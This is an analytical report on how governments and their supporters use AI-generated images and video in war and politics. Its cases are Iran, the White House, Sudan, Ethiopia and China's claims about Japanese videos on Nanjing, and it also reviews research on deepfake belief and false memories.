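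The government seems to have stopped short of faking Mojtaba Khamenei's speech. It issued his early messages in writing, and Independent Persian's *فارس تصویر منتسب به حضور مجتبی خامنه ای در مراسم تشییع پدرش* (2026) noted in July that it had still not released any recording of his voice. Voice cloning is easy, so the obstacle was probably not technical. Officials may have thought they could survive being caught altering a background, but that a fake speech from a supreme leader would cast doubt on every order he gave.

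### The "war room" video

Other people supplied the footage that the government did not. ASL19, a Canadian group that works on access to information in Iran, includes an AI video of Khamenei's supposed first speech in its collection of fact-checks, *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War*. In the video, he dismisses rumours about his health and urges the security forces not to harm protesters. That plea sounds more like what the video's maker wanted than like Iranian policy.

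On 7 April an X account in the name of Jackson Hinkle, an American commentator, posted a video of Khamenei walking into a military operations room and said that Iran had published it. In *Fact Check*, a report for the American site Lead Stories, Payne searched two news services and found no sign that Iran's state news agency or state broadcaster had released the video. The world's media would almost certainly have covered its release. The video also had blurred features, odd lighting and sudden glitches between frames. A detection tool rated it 71.1 percent likely to be AI-generated.

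That score is weak evidence on its own, and the visible glitches are more persuasive. But even proof that the video was AI-generated would not have shown who made it. It could have been a supporter who wanted to show a leader in command, someone who wanted people to think Iran had faked it, or an account holder seeking views. An official could also have quietly passed it to a friendly account, which a search for official posts would miss. Payne's evidence supports only the narrower finding that the claim of official publication was unsupported.

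A picture of rescuers pulling Ali Khamenei's body from rubble, which spread on 1 March, had also been falsely presented as an official Iranian release. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, found a SynthID watermark in it and no trace of it on Iranian websites. In both cases the invented official source made the picture more newsworthy, because a government's release of a photograph is an event, unlike most strangers' posts.

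Fakes about Khamenei's absence also reached established news outlets. Euronews wrote that officials had shown the public a cardboard cutout of him when they announced his appointment. ASL19 had compared a widely shared video of such a scene with the original footage, which shows a framed photograph, and concluded that AI had added the cutout. In July another AI video showed a cardboard cutout of Khamenei at his father's funeral. iFeng reports that many people believed it, even though X labeled it as made with Grok Imagine, an AI video generator.

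### Forty million mourners

Ali Khamenei's funeral took place in early July, more than four months after his death, with ceremonies in several Iranian cities and in Iraq. Officials forecast 15 to 20 million attendances in Tehran alone, AFP reported beforehand. Afterwards, Iran's state-run Press TV claimed more than 40 million participants overall and presented the funeral as proof of the Islamic Republic's "enduring popular legitimacy" in *How Imam Khamenei’s historic funeral demolished American, Israeli, Pahlavi, MKO narratives* (2026). Iran and Iraq have fewer than 150 million people between them, so the figure would mean that more than a quarter of their combined population attended, unless the organisers counted the same people in more than one city.

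Large crowds did come, as international journalists recorded. AI images of even larger ones also spread online. الدروبي (2026), in *داعمون للنظام ومعارضون يتشاركون صوراً مولّدة بواسطة الذكاء الاصطناعي لجنازة خامنئي*, an Arabic version of a report by the French broadcaster France 24, explains how journalists checked two of them:

- A video of a vast crowd at Tehran's Grand Mosalla mosque, with more than 370,000 views, showed a beige dome. France 24 had filmed the mosque that same day, and its dome is blue. A large arch between the minarets was also missing.
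- A picture of mourners around the Azadi Tower carried a SynthID watermark from ChatGPT's image generator. It showed rows of trees and buildings that do not appear on a satellite photograph of the square from 6 July. Several African news outlets had used the picture.

Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Image and Video Falsely Shared as Real Footage* examined a third image, of a procession with the coffin. The banners carried shapes that resembled Persian script but formed no words, and OpenAI's checking tool again found a watermark. The tool found no provenance metadata, a record attached to a file that describes how it was made. Files often lose this metadata as people share them, but a watermark survives a screenshot because it is in the pixels.

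Pro-government accounts posted the two pictures that France 24 checked, but France 24 didn't trace either to an official body. Press TV could cite the real crowds, and a number that nobody could verify, as evidence of mass loyalty. The fake pictures supported the same claim, and the state didn't have to answer for them. They may also have weakened that claim by giving sceptics a reason to doubt genuine pictures of a well-attended event.

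Opponents of the Iranian state used the fact-checks against it. *Manufactured Grief* (Mahoutchi, 2026) cites them as proof of the state's "funeral fraud". It was published on the website of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a coalition built around the exiled group that Press TV's headline calls the MKO, so each side was writing about a declared enemy. The fact-checks do not support the charge, because they exposed particular images from private accounts, and France 24 said that many people had attended.

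Even a full square is limited evidence of legitimacy, though Press TV treated everyone's attendance as support for the political system. Some people will have come out of love for Khamenei, others out of anger at the countries that killed him, and some may have come because an employer expected it.

Fars, the Revolutionary Guards' news agency, corrected one false image that would have helped the government. A clip from the funeral seemed to show Mojtaba Khamenei among the mourners, and a singer at the ceremony had announced that he was there. Fars published a clearer version and said the man was somebody else, Independent Persian reports. Fars had good reason to correct it, because the sighting would have done more damage if it had been disproved later.

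### When officials pass on fake battles

Official Iranian accounts sometimes spread deceptive AI material, either knowingly or because they failed to check it. According to ASL19, embassy accounts shared an AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in which cars appear from nowhere and an Israeli flag floats without a pole. An unrelated account seems to have posted it first. Other official accounts shared a photograph of a missile that appeared to have a dedication to Epstein's victims painted on it, but the original photograph had no writing.

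During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran's state television showed an AI picture of an Israeli fighter jet that Iran had supposedly shot down. In the picture, the grass around the wreck was untouched and the Star of David was in the wrong place. EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, reports in *The first AI war* that state television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

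The law of war permits some deception of an enemy, but the picture could not have deceived Israel's air force, which knew how many jets it had lost. It could only deceive the public, mainly Iranians, who had reason to want evidence that their armed forces were hitting back.

Israeli leaders also used AI in both wars. In June 2025 the foreign minister published footage that appeared to show a precise strike on the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, cites forensic analysis suggesting that the clip was probably AI-made, partly from stills in a 2021 article. The real attack killed relatives visiting prisoners, local residents and commuters. The clip had a more serious purpose than the picture of the jet, because it made a strike that killed civilians look as though it had hit only a gate.

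Early in the 2026 war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a video urging Iranians to overthrow their government, using AI to make him appear to speak Farsi. The dubbed campaign speeches in India used the same technique. Few Iranians would have believed he spoke Farsi, so the dubbing probably misled them less than it would have misled voters at home.

### The White House's films of real strikes

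A week into the war, the White House posted a video that mixed footage of real American attacks with clips from films, television series, video games and anime. Later videos on TikTok and X combined drone and missile strikes with scenes from *Top Gun*, *Iron Man* and the game *Call of Duty*. Gateway Journalism Review calls them "hype videos" and does not describe them as AI-generated. They served a similar political purpose to the Lego videos but were made with ordinary editing software.

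The White House published the videos under its own name, and anyone could tell the clips of Tom Cruise from the missile-camera footage, so the videos didn't raise the usual questions about who made them or what was real. McNeil notes that they were aimed at Americans. They gave citizens who had to pay for the war a familiar story in which their side is brave and wins in the end. A researcher told RTÉ that the American effort resembled a continuing domestic campaign, whereas Iran was competing for opinion around the world.

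Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago called it "sickening" to make entertainment by combining film clips with real footage of people being bombed. Footage of a strike from the air usually ends with the explosion, so it rarely shows who was in the building, and these videos could then cut to a superhero. The footage was genuine but gave only a partial picture of the war. The Pentagon also gave a partial picture in its early briefings, which played down the damage to American bases. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, later estimated that Iranian attacks had done about $5 billion of damage at 11 bases in seven countries.

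Cull says people belittle the enemy in every war, but he had not previously seen a president share such material himself. That may matter more for legitimacy than the choice of software, because a joke a president posts about a bombing becomes part of how the country explains the war.

### Slopaganda

Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard introduced the word "slopaganda" in a 2025 philosophy paper, and Oxford University Press made it its word of the year for 2026. It means AI-generated "slop" (low-quality content produced in volume) that serves the purposes of propaganda. In an essay on the Iran war that Asia Times republished, Alfano and Klincewicz define propaganda as communication intended to manipulate beliefs, emotions, attention or memory for political ends. The word "manipulate" makes this definition more negative than the one political scientists tend to use.

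They argue that distracted people scrolling through a feed see striking, usually negative images again and again without stopping to judge them. Most of these images make no claim that anyone could check. Nobody is supposed to believe that Trump spends time with a plastic Satan, but viewers may still associate the two. Some slopaganda does mislead people, either by design or because a joke spreads beyond those who would understand it, and false impressions are hard to remove. With an audience of millions, even a small average effect could sway an election or opinion about a war. Finally, as people learn to expect fakes, they start to reject authentic material and lose trust in trustworthy sources.

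The account of association fits the Lego videos better than the term does. McNeil calls the videos slick, and they are full of details that someone had to know and choose. Explosive Media succeeded with carefully written AI cartoons after its cheap videos with human presenters had failed, which suggests that wit mattered at least as much as volume.

Alfano and Klincewicz also open their essay with the White House montage, which by their own definition isn't slopaganda unless AI generated it. If real footage and old film clips can create the same associations, some of the harm they describe comes from propaganda on social media in general. They give examples and a plausible psychological explanation but don't measure whether the war videos changed anyone's opinions. Their claim that people will doubt everything is also hard to reconcile with their claim that these images get past people's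 defences, although both could be true of different people, or of the same person on different subjects.

### Ethiopia's imagined port

AI video can also depict what a country might gain from a war that hasn't started. On 9 September 2025, Ethiopia inaugurated the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD), which took 14 years and about $5 billion to build. *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions*, by Tesfaye and Pohjonen, describes an AI video that celebrates the dam with an imaginary concert and then announces "GERD 2.0 Coming Soon!" and "See you all in Assab!" Assab is a port in Eritrea, whose independence in 1993 left Ethiopia without a coast. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has called Ethiopia a "geographic prison".

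Other AI pictures show gleaming harbours, sailors in white uniforms and the Ethiopian army taking the port. In one AI song, the singer calls Assab "my bride". The images draw on a sense of loss that Tesfaye and Pohjonen consider one of the few political feelings that unite Ethiopians. The dam makes the fantasy more believable because Ethiopia finished one enormous project that others had opposed. The pictures do not show Eritreans defending Assab or what would happen to the people who live there.

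Tesfaye and Pohjonen treat this material as a way for the Ethiopian government to amplify its message, though there is less evidence for this than for the message itself. A former state minister shared the concert video, and a popular pro-government account posted similar claims, but the makers remain unidentified. Abiy's government says it wants access to the sea by peaceful means. It still gains something when enthusiasts depict Ethiopia taking that access by force, because they prepare the public for a war without committing the government to one.

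### Sudan, where people doubt real recordings

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. Suspicion of AI has arguably done more harm there than AI itself. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) finds that AI fakes make up a small part of the disinformation in Sudan, and that most of it is written or uses real footage out of context.

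State bodies have nonetheless contributed. Official accounts of the Sovereign Council, the governing body led by the army's commander, circulated an AI video of Jebel Marra, a mountain region in Darfur. The evidence for this is an interview Mohamed conducted for the study. In another case, from March 2024, a member of the public created an AI recording in which the RSF's leader, Hemedti, plots with civilian politicians before the war. The recording was openly labelled as AI-generated, but people later shared it without the label as authentic, and national television then helped to spread it.

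Mohamed also studied how people react to fakes, using roughly the hundred most-liked comments on each of two posts on X. The first post, by the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould, carried a cloned recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to plan an attack on civilians. About 82 percent of commenters distrusted the post and 9 percent trusted it. But only a tenth of the reasons Mohamed coded had to do with AI, while more than a third were attacks on the source. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what al-Burhan appeared to say in it.

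In the second post, from July 2023, a politician named Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was an AI fake, though it was authentic. He was seeking the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. The attempt failed. About 91 percent of commenters distrusted him and 2 percent believed him. Some thought he was a liar, and one told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Many pointed out that AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and overlapping voices.

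Both sets of commenters mostly reached the right answer, but often because they disliked the person posting. The samples are small, popular comments don't represent the public, and Mohamed excluded comments containing profanity. Still, the commenters' reasons suggest that the same people could believe a fake that suited them.

Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti was dead and that any video of him was AI-generated, or showed a double or even a robot. The story appears to have made people doubt the footage, although detection tools found no sign of fakery in it. When the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death, 47 percent distrusted it or were unsure. Prominent politicians had endorsed the story, and many Sudanese had reason to want it to be true.

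Accounts that support Iran's government claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a grieving woman at the Kahrizak morgue near Tehran, where bodies lay in the courtyard. The blog tunnelwall (2026) reposted a check by France 24 journalists, who established that the photograph was real by matching the wall behind her with two videos from the morgue and a satellite image. This took more work than making the accusation.

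## How does this differ from hostile disinformation?

Governments addressing their own citizens often sign their work, and some also disclose that they used AI. The South Korean Marine Corps never presented its video of a marine at his brother's wedding as real, so nobody has to verify it the way France 24's journalists had to verify the photograph from the Kahrizak morgue. Researchers and fact-checkers have mostly prepared for makers who hide their identity and want viewers to mistake a fake for a recording.

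### What people saw in Taiwan and India

Daepp and colleagues studied how people used generative AI around two national elections in 2024. They spoke to 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, in 55 interviews totalling 64 hours. In Taiwan they worked in the weeks around the 13 January election and spoke only to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials who track manipulation online. In India they also spoke to people who make political content. The lead researcher coded a fifth of the interviews first, reduced more than 100 codes to five themes, and then applied those themes to all the interviews.

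The defenders had prepared for hostile fakes of candidates, and they saw few. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter in India, said everybody had expected a "scorched earth future", but that campaigns mostly used the technology to reach voters and make political memes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal promoted or attacked its subject:

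| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Soft fake: a candidate's cloned voice singing | Auth fake: a candidate's speech dubbed into another language |
| Derogatory | Deep roast: a filter that gives users the face of an angry, scolding candidate | Deepfake: a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

"Deepfake" has its narrower, hostile meaning in this table, so the marines' videos would not count.

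Daepp and colleagues concluded that deceit was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way it affected politics. The Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade. Taiwan's defenders worried more about distortion, or promoting some accounts of events until others are hard to find. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, called this "crowding out" and compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. After a mistranslated government alert described a satellite passing overhead as a missile, bursts of posts appeared in which AI had reworded the same messages many times. Some such posts are opinion and some may be true, and a fact-checker who refuted one would leave the rest in place.

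This ranking is based on what people told the researchers, not on a count of posts. Defenders can report only the fakes they caught, so the study would miss any fake good enough to fool them. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so its account of their motives comes from the people fighting them. It also heard more from experts than from ordinary viewers. Still, defenders in two very different countries said they had expected more hostile fakes than they found.

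### What changes when the maker is a state

In the study, influencers and consultants in India avoided hostile fakes because they feared arrest, lawsuits or lost clients. States come up only in connection with Taiwan, where the worry was mainly about foreign interference. A government addressing its own citizens fits neither case. Like an influencer, it has a reputation to protect, but it controls the police and so has less reason to fear arrest.

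"Hidden" in the table refers to the use of AI, but a state can also hide its role in making the content. In 2023 the research firm Graphika identified AI-generated newsreaders in videos for an invented outlet called Wolf News, and attributed the videos to actors aligned with the Chinese state. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that this was the first time Graphika had seen such an operation use AI video of an invented person for political deception. The makers hid both the AI and their own identity. The Lego cartoons about the Iran war were visibly AI-generated, but viewers could not tell who was backing the group that made them.

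It also matters where the audience lives, because a state that misleads its own citizens is deceiving the people who are supposed to judge it, rather than interfering in other people's politics. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation newsletter (2026) summarises research on foreign influence by Kenton Thibaut of DFRLab, which studies online influence, covering China's response when the United States seized Venezuela's president. Disguised accounts that appeared to be Chinese spread AI memes on X linking the operation to oil. China's state television also made a song mocking the intervention, though it apparently hardly spread on X. Because the accounts were disguised, viewers could not allow for the source of the memes as they could for the song.

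A flattering video may or may not make factual claims. *Artificial Applause*, Li's article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, describes AI videos on YouTube that praise Taiwan's people and medicine and report news events that never happened. Their tone is similar to that of the Prabowo cartoon, but they could lead a viewer to believe something false. Li found it hard to tell what the makers wanted.

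The people depicted also differ more in their ability to consent than candidates do. A dead soldier can't authorise a portrayal, and a person in custody could in theory agree to an altered picture but has little power to prevent one.

The table below applies these distinctions to six cases.

| Case | AI use | Portrayal | Maker named? | Main audience | Factual claim? | Could the person shown consent? |
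|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeonpyeong marines | Announced | Promotional | Yes | Domestic | Hardly any | No, but their families could |
| Suharto's appeal | Disclosed in the post | Promotional | Yes, a party official | Domestic | Yes, about his record | No |
| Mojtaba Khamenei's portrait | Hidden | Promotional | Editor unknown | Mostly domestic | Implied: that the picture is recent | Yes, and he probably did |
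| Lego Trump | Obvious | Derogatory | Group named, backing disputed | Foreign | Some | Yes, but he did not |
| White House arrest photograph | Hidden | Derogatory | Yes | Domestic | Yes: that she wept | Yes, but she did not |
| Wolf News | Hidden | Pro-China, critical of the US | No | Probably foreign | Yes: that the outlet exists | It shows nobody real |

The audience at the cemetery knew what it was watching, so the marines' videos were close to soft fakes there. Shown without an explanation, the clip of Moon would belong in the hidden column. Makers can foresee that people will forward a video without its explanation, so it seems fair to judge the video partly by how it will look then.

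The table makes Khamenei's portrait look harmless. If he approved it, it was an auth fake, like a dubbed speech. But his consent would protect only him, and Iranians had a strong interest in knowing whether their new leader was well enough to rule. Putting an old image of his face on a new background made that harder to judge.

The Suharto video scores well on openness, but it left out the killings of 1965–66, and none of the columns covers omissions. Wolf News fits none of Daepp and colleagues' four categories, which they designed for portrayals of candidates.

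### False tears on a real arrest

In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph altered to show Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, undeterred by concern for its reputation.

Federal agents had arrested the woman in the photo over a protest against immigration enforcement at a Minnesota church. The White House's caption called her a "far-left agitator", according to the Associated Press (2026). NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* points out that the picture carried no watermark or other sign of alteration. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) adds that officials acknowledged the change only indirectly, in the deputy communications director's reply to critics. The Associated Press noted that the administration's earlier AI images had tended to look like cartoons. People who recognised them by that style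 would have missed this one.

The false expression changed the photo's message by making a woman under arrest look as if the government had broken her, though a defender could argue that the arrest was real and only the expression was false. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) quotes her lawyer as saying that she had been "calm and composed". The newspaper printed the two pictures side by side, with a red box and a line to show which one the White House had altered.

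Levy Armstrong called it "so degrading" to be reduced to "some scared crying woman". In IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, she compares the picture to how slaveholders disfigured people to frighten others out of revolt. If she is right, the post was a warning to potential protesters as well as entertainment for the president's supporters. She was also facing a federal charge, so the government had altered a picture of a defendant it might later have to prosecute before a jury.

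Open publication did help Levy Armstrong. Google's watermark checker initially flagged the picture, according to The Intercept (2026), but her defence didn't depend on it, because the homeland security secretary's account had already published the original. The day after the White House's post, she released her own video of the arrest. Critics knew whom to ask for an explanation and got an answer, though a dismissive one. It took a specialist firm to work out even roughly who was responsible for Wolf News. Someone arrested with no camera nearby might have had only the government's photographs to rely on.

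### The security ministry and the Nanjing videos

On 26 July 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, accused Japan's right wing of paying people to mass-produce AI videos that call the Nanjing Massacre a lie. Japanese troops killed huge numbers of civilians and prisoners after taking the city in December 1937, and the Tokyo war crimes tribunal devoted a chapter of its 1948 judgment to the atrocities. The ministry's commentary, *AI造不了真相，篡改洗不掉血痕* (2026), roughly "AI cannot make truth, and tampering cannot wash away bloodstains", warned that such videos could reach China, weaken the nation's collective memory of the war and contaminate the data used to train Chinese AI models. The foreign ministry repeated the charge three days later, according to Xinhua's *China says gravely concerned over use of AI to distort Japan's history* (2026).

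The ministry cited Asahi Shimbun, a leading Japanese newspaper. Other accounts of Asahi's reporting mostly describe a business. Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers* relays an 8 May Asahi report in which a man in his twenties recalls answering an advertisement for video editors. He turned scripts into AI pictures, for example of a Chinese person protesting loudly, and had "no particular ideology or grudge against foreigners". He was told to use real place names even in invented stories, and to make the sound easy to follow because most viewers were elderly. The article doesn't mention Nanjing or any direction by the Japanese government.

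In December 2025, CGTN (2025) cited an Asahi finding that one contractor had posted at least 14 advertisements in a year for videos "criticizing China". The following April, CGTN (2026) itself called the trade a "profit-making industrial chain". A Tokyo company that had placed similar advertisements told the Yomiuri Shimbun that "YouTube is for entertainment" and that its content need not be fully accurate, according to Asia News Network's *Videos plagiarised, reposted with false subtitles claiming Japan’s ‘Ryukyu belongs to China’*.

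The ministry also wrote that anti-Chinese content earned a reward of 1,000 yen for every 1,000 views. 环球网's *反华视频标价是普通视频3倍以上？* (2026), from the website of the party-run Global Times, suggests where that figure came from. A former civil servant had told Asahi that advertising on his anti-Chinese videos brought in about 1,000 yen per 1,000 views, compared with about 300 yen for videos about the baseball star Shohei Ohtani. The ministry had apparently described an ordinary advertising rate as a reward.

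Asahi's reporters describe one such man in PRESIDENT Online's *｢嫌中｣｢高市｣動画で2週間50万円稼ぐ…動画を量産する60代元国家公務員が悪びれずに放った｢妻子のため｣* (2026), an extract from their book. He switched from anti-Chinese videos to ones about Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and earned 500,000 yen in two weeks. After YouTube cut off his advertising income, he was planning a new channel and said he would keep supporting his wife and children this way. His switch suggests that a market for clicks can produce videos about a leader without the leader paying for them.

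To connect the videos to the Japanese state, the ministry cited more than 56 billion yen that Japan's foreign ministry had budgeted since 2015 for strategic communication overseas, and said the money was meant for smearing China. Global Times' *Japanese right-wingers use AI to whitewash aggression against China* (2026) converted the sum to $3.43 billion, which is about ten times too much. A fund for persuading foreigners is also unlikely to have paid for videos aimed at elderly people in Japan. 环球网 later pointed to a request by Japan's cabinet publicity office for about 6.6 billion yen to strengthen publicity at home, but that request is for the 2027 financial year, so the money cannot have paid for videos already online.

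It is less clear where the claim about Nanjing came from. 人民網日本語版's *動画1本5000円、日本右翼がAIで嘘を大量生産* (2026), from the Japanese-language site of People's Daily, attributes the lines denying the massacre to the ministry's article, but cites Asahi for the price of a clip that falsifies history. A commentary on the Pakistani site First Time credits Asahi with finding claims that the massacre was a lie. The ministry may therefore have taken the claim from Asahi or from someone else who cited it. Some of the paid videos may well deny the massacre, since denial has a long history on Japan's far right. The charge that the Japanese government paid for them has much less support.

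That charge nonetheless appears in a neutral-looking record, the automated monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Japanese Right-Wing Groups Use AI to Falsify Historical Videos Targeting China* (2026) describes the videos as "funded by significant government budgets". The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views and a label marking the summary as AI-generated, but a researcher who only counted entries could record a Japanese state operation. The same caution applies to the OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026), which concerns videos that falsely showed Taiwanese students supporting unification.

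On this evidence, the Japanese videos are private work with no known state role. They are derogatory, but whether their use of AI is obvious depends on the viewer. The editor, who was in his twenties, assumed that people would realise the stories were fiction. He was a poor judge of that because most of his viewers were elderly.

The ministry's commentary was signed and official and contained no synthetic video, yet it misled readers about who paid for the videos, and few people in China could easily compare it with Asahi's reporting in Japanese. The roles had been reversed a year earlier, in August 2025, when Japan's government protested about AI videos on Chinese social media that demeaned Hirohito, the wartime emperor, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Insulting Emperor Hirohito Spark Diplomatic Row Between China and Japan* (2025).

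### Does a named maker do less harm?

One argument for considering official media less dangerous than covert fakes is that people can see who posted it. Citizens know that a ministry wants to look good and can allow for that, as they do with advertisements. They can also demand an explanation, publish their own evidence and, in a democracy, vote. Many of the Sudanese commenters Mohamed studied judged a recording by who had posted it, which people can't do with an anonymous fake.

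But a government's name can also make a fake more convincing. A government has records and access that others lack, so people reasonably rely on it for facts such as whom it arrested and what happened. Viewers can discount a picture of the president as a superhero because they know why he posted it. They have less reason to discount a photograph of an arrest by the government's own agents. The White House's name probably made the tears more believable.

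The usual defences also work poorly against a signed official post. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she recognised a fake video of an American politician supporting a Taiwanese party because newspapers around the world would have covered a real one. That test fails for an official post, which gets coverage whether or not the picture is real. Platforms can remove accounts that hide who runs them, but a ministry posts under its own name. Daepp and colleagues also warn that authenticity-checking tools will raise false alarms over obvious, flattering content while neglecting broader efforts to push a narrative. The threat of prosecution, which restrained some Indian creators, is weaker when the maker's own government decides whom to prosecute.

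The value of openness seems to depend on what the maker discloses. The White House identified itself as the source of its picture but hid the alteration, so viewers knew whose picture it was but not that it had been altered. Golkar's official disclosed both, so his critics could go straight to arguing about Suharto.

It also depends on whether people can safely answer back. Levy Armstrong published her video and criticised the president in the press. An Iranian who disputed Khamenei's portrait, or a Chinese viewer who mocked an AI soldier's lines, would have risked punishment. In those countries, people may take an official name on a video mainly as a warning not to contradict it.

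### What officials should ask first

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considered whether democratic governments should use deepfakes in foreign policy. They examined several hypothetical scenarios. The seven factors that Byman and colleagues want officials to consider amount to these questions:

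- Is the deepfake likely to work?
- Who will see it?
- What harm could it do?
- Is it legal?
- Who or what is the target?
- What is the goal?
- Could anyone trace it back to the government?

They generally advise against using deepfakes. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), their shorter essay for Lawfare, again stresses the risk to a government's credibility. They also propose an approval process that would bring many different perspectives into each decision.

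Most of the answers to these questions count against the arrest photograph. The target was a private citizen facing prosecution, the audience included voters and possible jurors, and anyone involved could have predicted the harm to her. The loss of credibility is also easy to see, because the police sometimes need the public to believe a real photograph.

A government running a covert operation abroad risks embarrassment if its material is traced. But citizens should be able to trace their own government's pictures easily and see what officials changed.

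For memorial videos, officials should also ask whether the family consents and how viewers might understand the clip without its caption. The Marine Corps had time to ask both questions before its ceremony. A communications office that posts images every day will not convene a panel for each image, so it would need to set some rules in advance, starting with a ban on realistic changes to photographs of real people.

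## Does it change what people believe or remember?

In early February 2024, days before Indonesia's election, interviewers played two deepfakes to voters across the country. In one, Prabowo Subianto gave a speech in Arabic, which was likely to appeal to Muslim voters. In the other, party leader Surya Paloh scolded Anies Baswedan, the rival candidate his party backed. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports that 18.6 percent of respondents had already come across the Arabic speech and 28.2 percent believed it was real, while 23.2 percent had come across the Anies clip and 17.6 percent believed it.

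More people could believe a clip than had previously seen it because the interviewers played both clips to everyone before asking about belief. The 28.2 percent therefore measures how convincing the speech was to people who had just watched it, often for the first time, not how many Indonesians it had misled during the campaign. The flattering clip convinced more people than the hostile one, perhaps because voters check praise less carefully than blame. But the comparison involves only two clips, which also differed in subject and quality, so it can't confirm that explanation.

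Loyalty to a candidate explains part of the pattern. In November 2023, before the campaign, the survey's 1,919 respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Muhtadi and Wihardja used those ratings to predict whether the same people believed the clips in February, controlling for age, gender, income, education and religion. People who were keener on Anies were less likely to believe the clip that attacked him, a result statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Supporters of Anies and of the third candidate, Ganjar Pranowo, also seemed less likely to believe the clip that flattered Prabowo, but the evidence is weak, significant only at the 85 percent level. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe it.

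A clip shown in February can't have influenced the November ratings. When Muhtadi and Wihardja used February ratings instead, Prabowo's supporters did appear more likely to believe the speech. Supporters may have believed what suited them, or people who believed the speech may have warmed to Prabowo as a result. The partisan pattern was stronger for rumours and attacks that did not involve AI. The survey did not measure whether either clip changed anyone's vote.

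### Doctored photographs of public events

Psychologists tested how altered pictures affect memories of public events well before generative AI. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, used photographs of the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. The 299 participants saw original or digitally altered versions, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). Those who saw the altered Beijing picture estimated that more people had taken part. The altered Rome picture added unrest to a peaceful march, and those who saw it recalled more confrontation, damage and injuries. They also said they were less inclined to join future protests, which a government might value more than any change in their memories.

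Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013), in *False memories of fabricated political events*, went further and invented whole events. In 2010 the online magazine Slate asked its readers to take a survey about recent political moments, and 5,269 did so. Each reader saw three real events and one of five invented ones, all with photographs and captions. Half said they remembered the invented event, and 27 percent said they had seen it on the news. The share who remembered it varied widely:

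- Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to a controversial pastor: 68 percent
- Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning his daughter's sexuality: 65 percent
- Obama shakes hands with Iran's president: 47 percent
- Joseph Lieberman votes to convict President Bill Clinton: 40 percent
- George W. Bush entertains a baseball star at his ranch during the Hurricane Katrina disaster: 31 percent

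The Cheney picture was a genuine photograph with a false caption, yet it produced nearly as many false memories as the most successful forgery. The caption distorted a real exchange, which probably made it easier to accept. A state broadcaster might therefore achieve much of the same effect with real archive film and misleading narration.

Political leanings influenced some of these false memories. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember seeing Obama's handshake, and liberals were more likely to remember Bush's vacation. In a follow-up with 205 people, Frenda and colleagues found that an invented event seemed more realistic and easier to imagine when it fit what a person already thought of the politician. Readers who remembered more of the real events were also more likely to remember the false one.

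The readers were volunteers, and only about 5 percent called themselves conservative. Nobody read the captions without pictures, so how much the pictures added is unknown. Some readers may also have said they remembered an event because they assumed it had happened. Slate later told readers that one event was false and asked them which it was. Of the whole sample, 24 percent had claimed to remember the false event and still failed to pick it out. That is probably a safer estimate of firm false memories than half.

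### AI-edited pictures and video

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI edits have a similar effect. In the study, 200 Americans looked at 24 photographs for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two more. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set. For the groups that saw edited pictures, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the photographs, for example by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Finally, the researchers asked everyone what had been in the originals.

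| What the group saw second | False memories of the originals |
|---|---|
| The original photographs again | 18.9% |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% |
| AI videos made from AI-edited photographs | 38.7% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people who saw photographs that had been both edited and animated had about twice as many false memories as people who saw only the originals (about 4.6 versus 2.3, out of a possible 12). They were also about a fifth more confident in their false memories. Animating the photographs did not significantly increase false memories by itself, whether the photographs were original or edited, so most of the effect seems to come from the editing.

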